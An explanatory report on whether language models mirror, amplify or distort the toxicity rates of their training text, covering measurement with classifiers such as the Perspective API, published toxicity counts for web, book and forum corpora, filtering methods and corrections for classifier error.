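# Toxicity rates in language models compared with their training text

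## What would it mean for a model to mirror, amplify or distort a toxicity rate?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can use them to produce new text. It learns these probabilities from a corpus, a very large body of text that people have written, such as web pages, books, news articles and forum posts. Most of this text is civil, but a small share is hostile or abusive, and language models sometimes produce such text too. They might do so about as often as it occurs in their corpus, more often, less often, or in a different form.

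### Tokens, prompts and toxicity scores

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of a word. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the paper on a large model named Gopher, describes the usual scheme, in which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes stretches of the corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it assigns to the token that came next in the text.

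Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text. A user supplies a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text. The process then repeats. The text after the prompt is called the continuation, whether the model generated it or the original human author wrote it. Generation is called unprompted when the only input is a symbol marking the start of a text. Chat assistants are base models that have gone through post-training, a later round of training on instructions, demonstrations or people's preferences.

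Toxicity here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The definition comes from the Perspective API, a free online classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), an early and widely used test of toxic output, counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher, and most later work does the same. The toxicity rate is the share of texts that reach this threshold. The score itself can't be read as a rate because, as *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out, Jigsaw normalises it against a set of comments that is half toxic, a mix found in no real corpus.

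### Three numbers and four outcomes

The base rate is the share of text units in the training corpus that count as toxic. A unit may be a sentence, a passage of fixed length or a whole document. The output rate is the share of a model's generated units that count as toxic. The amplification ratio is the output rate divided by the base rate.

A model with a ratio of 1 mirrors its corpus, one with a higher ratio amplifies the corpus's toxicity, and one with a lower ratio attenuates it. At any ratio, a model can also distort the make-up of the toxic text by changing its targets, words or registers (varieties of language tied to a setting, such as news prose or forum insults). Suppose 1% of a corpus is toxic, with swearing in fiction dialogue making up 0.6% of the corpus and abuse of ethnic groups 0.4%. If a model's output is 0.4% swearing and 0.6% abuse of ethnic groups, its ratio is exactly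 1, but its readers meet ethnic abuse one and a half times as often as readers of the corpus would.

Research on other biases often measures amplification by subtraction. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied how often an image generator depicts women in various jobs. They measured how far the percentage of women was from 50% in the generated images, then subtracted the same distance for the training images. This works for a two-sided balance but not for anything rare. A rise in toxicity from 1% to 10% would count as a reduction because 10% is closer to 50%. A ratio avoids this problem, but when the base rate is very small, a modest number of classifier errors can change the ratio a lot.

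*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models are "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias", rejecting the common reply that they merely reflect their data. It adds that models show biases absent from the data, such as a preference for machine-written text. This evidence is about bias in general and may not apply to hostile language. There is a theoretical reason to expect base models, at least, to mirror their training text closely.

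### Why next-token training predicts mirroring

Pretraining reduces a quantity called cross-entropy. Write p(x) for the probability of a text x in the corpus and q(x) for the probability that the model assigns to it. Cross-entropy is the average of −log q(x) over texts drawn from the corpus, and it splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy of the corpus, H(p), is the same for every model, so minimising cross-entropy means minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q). This divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the minimum is reached when the model matches the distribution of the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on model confidence, makes the same point. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states that, for every context that occurs in the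 corpus, the unique minimiser is the true distribution of the next word.

The product of those next-word probabilities is the probability of a whole text, so the model's distribution over whole texts also equals the corpus distribution. If q(x) = p(x) for each text x, the two also agree on the total probability of any set of texts, such as toxic texts, recipes, or insults aimed at one particular group. A perfect fit would therefore preserve both the overall toxicity rate and the share of each kind of toxic text, which rules out amplification and distortion.

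A model can match the toxic share of its training data without fitting everything else perfectly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider multiplying the probability of every text in some class by a factor s, then rescaling so the total stays 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals the class's share of the output minus its share of the data, up to sign. They apply this to texts whose probability exceeds a threshold, but the calculation works for any class. A model that overproduces toxic text could therefore lower its loss by slightly reducing the probability of all toxic text by the same factor, and training pushes the model in that direction wherever the network can represent the change.

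Training puts little pressure on a model to match the rate of a rare class. If 1.475% of the texts in a corpus are toxic, and a model matches the corpus perfectly except that it doubles this share to 2.95%, its extra loss is about 0.005 nats per text (the nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). That is far less than the typical loss on a single token. Kalai and colleagues also note that matching the training distribution exactly would need prohibitively large amounts of data, so real models only approximate it.

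The mechanism has some experimental support. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves a related equivalence. However outputs are sorted into classes, a model's confidence in its most likely class is accurate exactly when no simple reweighting of that class would lower the loss. The paper also reports more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. For example, among questions where about 70% of a model's sampled answers agreed in meaning, roughly 70% of those majority answers were correct. The classes in these experiments were answers to questions, so the results don't measure toxicity.

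Other results fit mirroring less well. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey questions whose answers reflected the majority opinions of two demographic groups, in eleven mixtures with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, produced models whose answers were more lopsided than the mixture. This persisted when they compared full answer distributions instead of top answers, and when they tested the models on the training examples. Training on multiple-choice opinions in a small specialised corpus differs greatly from pretraining on the web, but the finding is a reason to measure mirroring rather than assume it.

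### How context changes the rate

Even a perfect fit produces the base rate only if the model writes in the same mix of situations as the corpus. Let c stand for a context, such as a forum thread or a news report. Then

P(toxic) = Σ P(c) × P(toxic | c), summed over all contexts c

P(c) is how often a context c comes up, and P(toxic | c) is how often text in that context is toxic. Pretraining shapes the model's P(toxic | c), but when the model is prompted, P(c) depends on whoever writes the prompts.

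Imagine a corpus in which forum contexts make up 5% of the text and are toxic 20% of the time, while everything else is toxic 0.5% of the time. The base rate is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.01475, or 1.475%. Now take a model that has learned both conditional rates exactly, and give it forum prompts half the time. Its output rate is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.1025, or 10.25%. That is about seven times the base rate, with no amplification learned in training. Other combinations are just as easy to work out:

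| Case | Forum share of contexts | Toxic share in forum text | Toxic share elsewhere | Overall rate | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 5% | 20% | 0.5% | 1.475% | – |
| Perfect conditionals, half forum prompts | 50% | 20% | 0.5% | 10.25% | 6.95 |
| Perfect conditionals, no forum prompts | 0% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.34 |
| Doubled forum toxicity, corpus mix of contexts | 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 2.475% | 1.68 |
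| Doubled forum toxicity, few forum prompts | 2.5% | 40% | 0.5% | 1.49% | 1.01 |

The model in the bottom row is twice as toxic as its corpus in forum contexts, but its overall ratio looks like mirroring because its users seldom ask for forum text. Changing the mix of contexts also changes where the toxic text comes from. Forum writing supplies 68% of the toxic text in the corpus, but 98% of the toxic output when half the prompts come from forums.

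Seshadri and colleagues found this effect in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They compared the share of women in images generated for 62 occupations with the share in training images whose captions named the same occupation. By the subtraction measure, the model appeared to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 percentage points on average. But the prompts gave only the occupation ("A photo of the face of an engineer"), whereas 59.5% of the captions stated a gender, and captions did so more often when the person was atypical for the job, as with female mechanics. When they excluded captions that mentioned gender, the figure fell to 8.66 points. It fell to 4.35 when they kept only the remaining captions that most resembled the prompts, and to 0.68 when they instead used the training captions themselves as prompts. Most of the original figure therefore came from comparing unlike contexts, though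 the last 0.68 points were statistically distinguishable from zero, so a little amplification may be real.

### What a matched comparison requires

A matched comparison scores the corpus and the model's output with the same classifier and threshold, on texts of the same length and kind. Otherwise, the ratio between their toxicity rates could come from a difference in any of these rather than from the model.

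The training text and the model's output need to be scored with the same version of the classifier. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues describe a later rescoring of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts, in which around 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. If a training corpus's scores shifted as much, a model that exactly matched the corpus's toxicity rate would appear to halve it when the corpus was scored with the old version and the output with the new one. New comparisons using Perspective will soon be impossible, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

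A longer text has more chances to contain something toxic. If 1.475% of sentences are toxic, independently of one another, then 31% of 25-sentence documents contain at least one toxic sentence. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any input, so the score for a long corpus document reflects only its opening, while the score for a short continuation covers the whole text.

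The same arithmetic applies to two popular statistics. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt and reported the average of the highest score (the expected maximum toxicity) and the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic (the toxicity probability). With no prompt, a model that perfectly mirrored the example corpus would have a toxicity probability of 31%. Comparing that with a base rate of 1.475% would wrongly suggest a twentyfold amplification. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) uses "toxicity probability" differently, to mean the average score across outputs.

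Hartmann and colleagues found that studies used thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting them, and a higher threshold lowers any toxicity rate. The kind of text includes both register and context. Gehman and colleagues built their prompts from 25,000 sentences in each of four toxicity bands, because toxic sentences are otherwise scarce. This is a sensible way to test for bad behaviour, but it makes toxic contexts far more common than they are on the web. A fair benchmark for output from such prompts is human continuations of the same prompts, not the corpus-wide base rate.

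### Where a rate can change

The toxicity rate can first change when developers select the training text. In training Gopher, Rae and colleagues sampled some sources more heavily than others. Their own web collection made up about a fifth of the available tokens but 48% of the training sample, while computer code made up 18% of the tokens and 3% of the sample. The relevant base rate is therefore the rate in the weighted and filtered text that reaches the model. Researchers can also set this rate deliberately. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models whose pretraining data contained from 0% to 25% text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse.

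Pretraining may then fit that text well or badly. Decoding, the procedure that turns token probabilities into text, can also change the toxicity rate, because the cross-entropy argument assumes sampling from the model's full distribution and developers seldom do that. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) explains that base models drift away from human text as their output grows longer, so standard methods suppress unlikely tokens, trading variety for quality. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value; Gehman and colleagues used 0.9. Its effect on toxicity depends on how probable hostile words are at the points where they would occur.

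Prompting changes the mix of contexts, and as expected, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* reports that more toxic input led to more toxic output. It also reports that instruction-tuned models, such as Mistral 7B Instruct, were less toxic than their base versions. This kind of post-training often trains a model to earn a reward or satisfy a preference instead of matching the corpus, in which case the cross-entropy argument no longer applies.

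If each stage's effect is a ratio, measured with the earlier stages in place, the effects multiply. Post-training that cuts a rate to a tenth, followed by prompts that raise it tenfold, gives an overall ratio of 1, even though neither stage mirrored the rate. A single measurement on a finished assistant cannot separate these two effects. Similarly, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that any stage of training could amplify, preserve or dampen social bias in the data, and that the field lacks studies that quantitatively connect data to model across all the stages.

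## How much toxic text do web, book and forum corpora contain?

Published rates of toxic text range from about 0.2% of documents to 24% of a corpus. Much of that range exists because researchers counted different things. Even under a single method, some kinds of text are far more toxic than others, and novels score higher than news and much of the web.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label three million web pages as safe, toxic or "topical", meaning a neutral treatment of a harmful subject, such as a history of riots. One million pages came from each of three sources: Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many corpora start from; C4, a cleaned version of a 2019 snapshot of that archive; and FineWeb, a newer filtered collection. GPT-4o labelled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages toxic, compared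 with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb.

These rates cover much more than hostile language, because the toxic label includes hate and violence, sexual content, illegal activity, self-inflicted harm and "ideological harm" such as health disinformation. Sexual pages made up more than half of Common Crawl's toxic share. In FineWeb the largest category was self-inflicted harm, at 1.6% of pages. Across the three sources, most self-inflicted harm pages concerned extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts, and a page that promotes a dangerous diet may contain no hostile language. Hate and violence, the category closest to toxicity as Perspective defines it, made up only 0.2% of Common Crawl pages and 0.3% in each of the filtered corpora. These figures probably understate rude language, since the scheme has no category for ordinary insults or swearing.

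In an earlier study, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) used keyword rules to look for sexual and hateful content in Common Crawl. Mendu and colleagues object that keywords cannot separate abuse from text such as medical advice about self-harm.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, scored two smaller corpora sentence by sentence with an open classifier. One was the BabyLM corpus, about 100 million words of child-directed speech, subtitles, children's books and similar text, meant to approximate what a child hears and reads. The other was their reconstruction of the Wikipedia and book text used to train BERT, an early Google model. The classifier flagged 3.12% of sentences in the BabyLM corpus as toxic, compared with 0.95% in the BERT corpus. They suspected the classifier was oversensitive, so they read 200 of the flagged BabyLM sentences and found that the vast majority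 did contain slurs or highly aggressive language.

### Older counts

Most older figures come from Perspective, with texts scoring 0.5 or more counted as toxic. Gehman and colleagues applied it to WebText, the corpus of about eight million pages used to train OpenAI's GPT-2, and to OpenWebText, a public recreation. They also scored 100,000 random sentences from BooksCorpus, the roughly 7,000 books used to train GPT-1. Gopher's developers scored their corpus, MassiveText, in passages of up to 100 tokens, sampled in the proportions used for training, and then as whole documents.

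*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) ran Perspective over a version of C4 without its usual word filter and over the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection whose 22 sources include books, code, court opinions and medical papers. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) scored a mixed corpus in samples of 2,000 tokens. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's model of that name, used a version of the hate-speech classifier HateBERT that was further trained on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about various social groups.

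Two papers measure toxicity outside modern English web text. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024) gives 97.41% of its texts a toxicity score of 0.0 and treats only scores above 0.99 as toxic, so at most 2.59% count as toxic. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) covers public-domain books and newspapers in several languages. A language model graded the texts from 0 to 3 on five kinds of toxicity.

| Corpus | Unit scored | Classifier | Counts as toxic | Rate | Measured by |
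|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web page | GPT-4o, five harms | "Toxic" label | 4.1% | Mendu and colleagues |
| FineWeb | Web page | GPT-4o, five harms | "Toxic" label | 3.9% | Mendu and colleagues |
| C4 | Web page | GPT-4o, five harms | "Toxic" label | 2.1% | Mendu and colleagues |
| C4 without word filter | Share of data | Perspective | 0.5 | 24.2% | Longpre and colleagues |
| WebText | Document | Perspective | 0.5 | 4.3% | Gehman and colleagues |
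| OpenWebText | Document | Perspective | 0.5 | 2.1% | Gehman and colleagues |
| Chinese web text | Text | Toxicity classifier | 0.99 | At most 2.59% | *ChineseWebText 2.0* |
| BooksCorpus | Sentence | Perspective | 0.5 | 9.1% | Gehman and colleagues |
| Public-domain books and newspapers | Text | Llama 3.1 | 3 out of 3 | 0–3% | *Toxicity of the Commons* |
| BabyLM corpus | Sentence | Open classifier | "Toxic" label | 3.12% | Trhlik and colleagues |
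| BERT corpus (reconstruction) | Sentence | Open classifier | "Toxic" label | 0.95% | Trhlik and colleagues |
| The Pile | Share of data | Perspective | 0.5 | 19.3% | Longpre and colleagues |
| Mixed corpus | 2,000-token sample | Trained classifier | 0.5 | 4.14% | *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* |
| MassiveText | Passage of up to 100 tokens | Perspective | 0.5 | 0.8% | Gopher's developers |
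| MassiveText | Document | Perspective | 0.5 | 0.6% | Gopher's developers |
| Llama 2 data (English) | Document | HateBERT with ToxiGen | 0.5 | About 0.2% | *Llama 2* |

WebText and MassiveText make the fairest comparison of two corpora from different laboratories, because both have a toxic-document rate measured with Perspective at the same threshold. WebText's rate is about seven times MassiveText's. Gopher's developers suggest that the two companies' different ways of selecting text may explain the gap. Updates to Perspective between the two measurements could also explain some of it.

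The Llama 2 figure is low partly because of how Meta computed it. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open corpus that also reviews other developers' data, Meta scored each line of a document and averaged the results. A 20-line page with five lines scoring 0.9 and the rest 0.02 would average 0.24, so it would count as clean although a quarter of its lines are abusive. A document reaches the 0.5 threshold only if it is hostile for most of its length. ToxiGen also concerns prejudice against social groups, so a classifier trained on it may miss swearing that Perspective would flag.

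At the other extreme, Longpre and colleagues report rates more than twice as high as any other in the table. These rates probably measure the share of text rather than the share of documents, since removing the Pile's few but very long books took out 6.9% of the data. Highly toxic documents were also longer than average, by a factor of about 3.5 in the Pile and 2.5 in C4. If those multiples hold at the 0.5 threshold, only about 5.5% of the Pile's documents and 10% of C4's are toxic, which is much closer to the other results. The way long documents were scored could explain more of the gap. Longpre and colleagues do not say how they scored texts too long for Perspective, and taking the highest score of any passage would flag many more documents than scoring only the opening.

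### Why fiction scores above news

Longpre and colleagues found that books were the most toxic category in the Pile, with much more profanity and sexual content than the rest. Books also scored high on a measure of writing quality, since novels are carefully written even when their characters shout, threaten people and have sex. Gehman and colleagues quote a BooksCorpus sentence that Perspective flagged, in which a character bellows that another will always be a "mutt" and adds cruder insults. Perspective scores the words themselves, so it flags the sentence even though a reader would see it as a portrait of an angry man.

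*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* reports a wide range of toxicity within one corpus. The most toxic part was BookCorpus2, a collection of unpublished books, where 18% of samples scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. The least toxic part was NIH ExPorter, which describes medical research grants, at 0.1%. The same classifier scored samples of the same length from both, so the 180-fold difference must come from the text or from how the classifier handles different registers.

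Dialogue probably explains the BabyLM result as well. Much of that corpus is transcribed speech and subtitles, in which people address each other directly, and insults in conversation are usually aimed at the person being addressed. Trhlik and colleagues found nearly as many pronouns as nouns in the corpus, whereas nouns clearly outnumber pronouns in the BERT text.

Encyclopaedia articles rarely contain dialogue of this kind, and their editors remove abuse. Wikipedia had the lowest toxicity of any part of MassiveText. Code from GitHub scored higher than expected, but Gopher's developers attributed this to the classifier, which Jigsaw had built for online comments.

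News falls in between, and its rate depends on whether the classifier scores the subject or the tone. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers for topic, quality and toxicity and ran them on more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl. Adult pages and online communities had the most toxic content, but the toxicity classifier also flagged pages on "sensitive subjects", most of which were news articles about topics such as war and protest. *Toxicity of the Commons* reports a similar problem with old newspapers. Violence was the category with the most scores above zero, and the language models used for grading gave such scores to almost any description of a violent event.

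Some book collections are less toxic than BooksCorpus. Books made up 27% of the MassiveText training sample, and 0.8% of all passages in the sample were toxic. Even if every toxic passage had come from a book, about 3% of book passages would have been toxic, a third of the BooksCorpus rate. MassiveText's books date from 1500 to 2008, whereas BooksCorpus contains unpublished modern works. Public-domain books also seldom received the top toxicity grade. High toxicity rates therefore seem specific to recent amateur fiction, although the MassiveText rate is for passages and the BooksCorpus rate is for single sentences.

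A model that had learned BooksCorpus perfectly would produce a lot of text that Perspective scores as toxic, much of it fictional dialogue. A toxicity rate alone cannot show whether a model is writing a quarrel in a novel or abusing its user.

### Where WebText's toxic pages came from

WebText and OpenWebText both consist of pages that Reddit users linked to, and their compilers used a page's popularity on Reddit as a rough sign of quality. OpenWebText includes only pages linked in posts with a net score of at least three votes. Gehman and colleagues traced its pages to the sites that published them and to the subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) where users shared them.

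News sites rated poorly for factual accuracy supplied fewer pages than reliable ones, but a larger share of their pages was toxic. The correlation between a site's reliability and its toxic share was −0.35, a moderate link with many exceptions. At least 3% of OpenWebText (212,000 pages) had been shared on subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined (restricted access to). These pages were substantially more toxic than pages shared elsewhere.

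WebText has no record of where its pages came from, so Gehman and colleagues could check only the pages that also appear in OpenWebText, at least 2.3 million of them. At least 12% of the shared pages with a reliability rating came from news sites of low or mixed reliability. At least 63,000 of the shared pages had appeared on banned or quarantined subreddits, including 40,000 from The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 from the banned forum WhiteRights. These figures are all lower bounds because more than two thirds of WebText went unchecked.

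These numbers show where toxic pages were concentrated, which may differ from where most of them came from. OpenWebText has about 168,000 toxic pages (2.1% of eight million). If a tenth of the 212,000 pages from banned and quarantined subreddits were toxic, they would supply only about an eighth of that total. A page can also be shared on several subreddits, so its presence on an extremist forum does not prove that it entered the corpus from there. OpenAI blocked a list of offensive subreddits when it built WebText, but WebText was still twice as toxic as OpenWebText, its imitation.

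Perspective also gives separate scores for threats, insults, attacks on identity and other categories. OpenWebText had a lower overall rate of toxic pages than WebText, but a slightly larger share of its pages scored 0.5 or higher for threats (5.5% against 4.2%) and for attacks on identity (5.5% against 5.0%).

### Forum posts

WebText consists of pages that Reddit users link to, which are mostly news and articles. It contains little of what the users write to each other, so its toxicity rate doesn't show how toxic Reddit's own threads are. For social media in general, Gehman and colleagues cite a 2018 study of Twitter by Founta and colleagues, which put abusive content at between 0.1% and 3%. They conclude that the two web corpora may reflect the natural rate of toxicity online. However, WebText's rate is above that range, and the range is so wide that falling inside it would be weak evidence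 for their conclusion.

Parmar and colleagues found that online communities were among the most toxic parts of the web, but that conversational text was scarce. Company and personal websites, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of Common Crawl documents. Forum hostility therefore has a limited effect on the overall toxicity rate of a corpus of unselected web pages.

The share of toxic text in a training set depends partly on how much of each source the developer includes. In a survey of language models, Longpre and colleagues estimated that forums, social media and other conversations made up 2% of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model but 50% for Google's LaMDA and PaLM. If 5% of such text were toxic in both cases, it would add 0.1 percentage points to the toxicity rate of LLaMA's training data and 2.5 points to that of PaLM's.

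### What filters remove

Every web corpus described here except raw Common Crawl has undergone some selection. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 17 models from 2023 or earlier and found that all had a quality filter but only four had a toxicity filter. Quality filters are a poor substitute for toxicity filters, because documents that a standard quality classifier rated high had similar levels of profanity and toxicity to those it rated low.

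The simplest toxicity filter is a list of forbidden words. The original C4 drops any document that contains even one word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. Longpre and colleagues tested this list alongside Perspective filters of different strictness:

| Filter | Share of the Pile removed | Share of C4 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective score above 0.95 | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Above 0.9 | 2.6% | 5.1% |
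| Above 0.7 | 9.2% | 14.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 19.3% | 24.2% |
| Above 0.3 | 39.9% | 39.2% |
| Word list | 29.3% | 21.4% |

The word list removes more of the Pile than a Perspective cutoff of 0.5 does, but less of C4 than the cutoff does. Document length is a likely reason, because the Pile's documents are on average 2.4 times as long as C4's and the filter removes a whole document for a single match. If each thousand words had a 1% chance of containing a listed word, the filter would remove about 63% of 100,000-word novels.

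Word lists filter out pornography better than hate. Mendu and colleagues found that sexual pages fell from 2.2% of Common Crawl to 0.5% of C4, while toxic pages about hate and violence rose slightly, from 0.2% to 0.3%. C4's other cleaning steps may have caused that rise, because they remove many shopping pages, which are seldom hateful, and so increase the share of everything that remains. This also helps explain why "topical" pages were twice as common in C4 as in Common Crawl, and three times as common in FineWeb.

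Gopher's developers filtered web pages with SafeSearch, Google's system for hiding explicit search results, which draws on various signals about a page. They chose it over word lists, citing evidence that such lists delete a disproportionate amount of harmless text associated with minority groups. SafeSearch is designed to find explicit pages, not rude ones, and the developers applied it only to their own web collection, about half of the training sample, so it can be only part of the reason for MassiveText's low toxicity rate.

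A trained classifier gives finer control, but the developer must choose a threshold. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.3 removes more than forty times as much of the Pile. After filtering at 0.5, no remaining document scores above 0.5 on the same classifier, but a long document can score low overall and still contain an abusive passage. Filtering can also raise the toxic share of a corpus. Longpre and colleagues built a version of C4 without its least toxic 7.8%, which raises the toxic share from 24.2% to about 26.2%.

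Strict thresholds also remove text that developers want to keep. Parmar and colleagues found that the sensitive subjects their toxicity classifier flagged had the third-highest share of high-quality documents of any topic. To avoid this loss, Mendu and colleagues trained a filter named HarmFormer to separate harmful pages from neutral discussion of the same subjects, using 253,000 of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled. In tests it found 81% of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled toxic. Removing that proportion from FineWeb would reduce its toxic share from 3.9% to roughly 0.7%. That is still more than the share of MassiveText documents that Perspective flagged, but it reflects a much broader definition of harm.

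Other developers leave the documents in place. Meta kept toxic text in the Llama 2 data because it expected the model to generalise better with it. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* keeps toxic samples and adds information about their toxicity, so the share of toxic text stays the same. Trhlik and colleagues instead had a larger model, Llama 3.3, rewrite toxic sentences in the BabyLM corpus in inoffensive words with the same meaning. This lowers the toxicity rate without removing the sentences' topics.

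## How far can the measured rates be trusted?

Nearly all published toxicity rates come from classifiers rather than human readers. Classifiers miss some toxic texts and flag some harmless ones. Harmless texts vastly outnumber toxic ones in most corpora, so if a classifier flags even a small share of the harmless texts, its wrong flags can outnumber its correct ones.

### Correcting for classifier errors

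A classifier's sensitivity is the share of truly toxic texts that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless texts that it leaves unflagged. The measured rate adds the right flags to the wrong ones:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

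true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a corpus of 10,000 texts contains 100 toxic ones, a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% would flag 80 of the toxic texts and 297 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The measured rate would be 3.8% instead of the true 1%, and almost four in five flags would be wrong. The table compares this corpus with the output of three imaginary models.

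| Text | True rate | Specificity | Measured rate | True ratio | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 1% | 97% | 3.8% | – | – |
| Model that mirrors the corpus | 1% | 97% | 3.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Model that doubles the rate | 2% | 97% | 4.5% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Model that mirrors the corpus, but whose text confuses the classifier more | 1% | 95% | 5.75% | 1 | 1.5 |

The model that doubles the rate looks less toxic than the mirroring model in the bottom row. A matched comparison requires using one classifier for both corpus and output, but this removes the problem only if the classifier is equally accurate on both.

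The formula recovers the true rate only when the error rates are known precisely. If the specificity in the first row were 98%, the same measured rate would imply that 2.3% of the corpus is toxic. At 96% it would imply −0.3%, which is impossible. To estimate a specificity of 97% to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 4,500 harmless texts.

A low measured rate means that few documents can have been wrongly flagged. Perspective flagged 0.6% of MassiveText documents, so its specificity on that corpus must be roughly 99.4% or better, well above the 97% in the example. It flagged 2.1% of OpenWebText, so its specificity there could be as low as about 98%. These rates don't show how many toxic documents Perspective missed.

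Small samples add random error. Reliably telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 texts from each source with a perfect classifier, and about 10,500 from each with the classifier in the example. Larger samples reduce this error but not the classifier's bias.

A text that scores 0.5, the usual threshold, may be much less than 50% likely to be toxic. Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores, but this reading holds only when about half the texts are toxic, as in Jigsaw's calibration set. If 1% of a corpus is toxic, and its toxic and harmless texts score like those in the calibration set, Bayes' rule gives a text scoring 0.5 a 1% chance of being toxic. The chance is 8% at a score of 0.9 and 50% at 0.99. The low rates in MassiveText suggest that ordinary documents are easier to recognise as harmless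 than the calibration texts were, so the true chances are probably higher than these.

### One corpus, several rates

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured toxic language in ten corpora using a classifier and a taxonomy of potentially offensive words. The classifier, trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter, scored each sentence separately. They counted a whole document as toxic if it contained even one flagged sentence or word.

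The classifier flagged 16.5% of OpenWebText and the word taxonomy flagged 13.8%, while Perspective flagged 2.1%. The table's Perspective rate for C4 comes from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021).

| Corpus | Kind of text | Median length in tokens | Sentence classifier | Word taxonomy | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 10 | 1.1% | 0.9% | – |
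| C4 | Filtered web pages | 227 | 5.8% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| OpenWebText | Pages linked on Reddit | 634 | 16.5% | 13.8% | 2.1% |
| peS2o | Scientific papers | 4,582 | 9.6% | 17.0% | – |

The word taxonomy ranks scientific papers as the most toxic text in the table, mainly because they are long. OpenWebText has more than three times as many offensive words per million tokens as peS2o (458 against 135, excluding terms for minorities), but the typical peS2o paper is seven times as long as the typical OpenWebText document. Matching against a word list also counts clinical terms and quotations in studies of abuse the same way as insults.

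The classifier's results depend on document length in the same way. If every sentence has 25 tokens, every document has the median length for its dataset, and sentences are flagged independently of each other, the document rates imply that the classifier flagged about 0.7% of sentences in OpenWebText and 0.05% in peS2o. Sentences in OpenWebText would then be 13 times as likely to be flagged, although the document rates differ by a factor of less than two.

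Length may also explain most of the gap between Perspective and the other two methods on OpenWebText. The median page there has 3,185 characters, and Perspective scored only the first 501. If that limit already applied in 2020, and toxic passages are spread evenly through the pages, a rate of 2.1% for the openings would mean that about 13% of pages contain a toxic passage somewhere, which is close to what Elazar and colleagues found. Both rates would then be roughly right, one for the openings of pages and the other for whole pages.

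The taxonomy's 0.01% rate for C4 is low because C4's word filter had already removed most toxic pages, so the rate mostly measures how well that filter worked. The filter left only 47 uses of general offensive words among 154 billion tokens, but it also left 158,000 potentially offensive terms for minorities. The three methods give rates for C4 ranging from 0.01% to 5.8%.

### Comparing classifiers with human readers

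Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective by reading 100 OpenWebText documents and 100 texts generated by GPT-2. Their judgments agreed with Perspective's on 88% of the documents and 80% of the generated texts. The correlation between their judgments and Perspective's scores was also weaker for the generated texts (0.65) than for the documents (0.83). Less reliable scores on generated text could make a model seem to amplify the toxicity of its training text when it doesn't, but with 100 texts of each kind, the eight-point gap in agreement could be chance.

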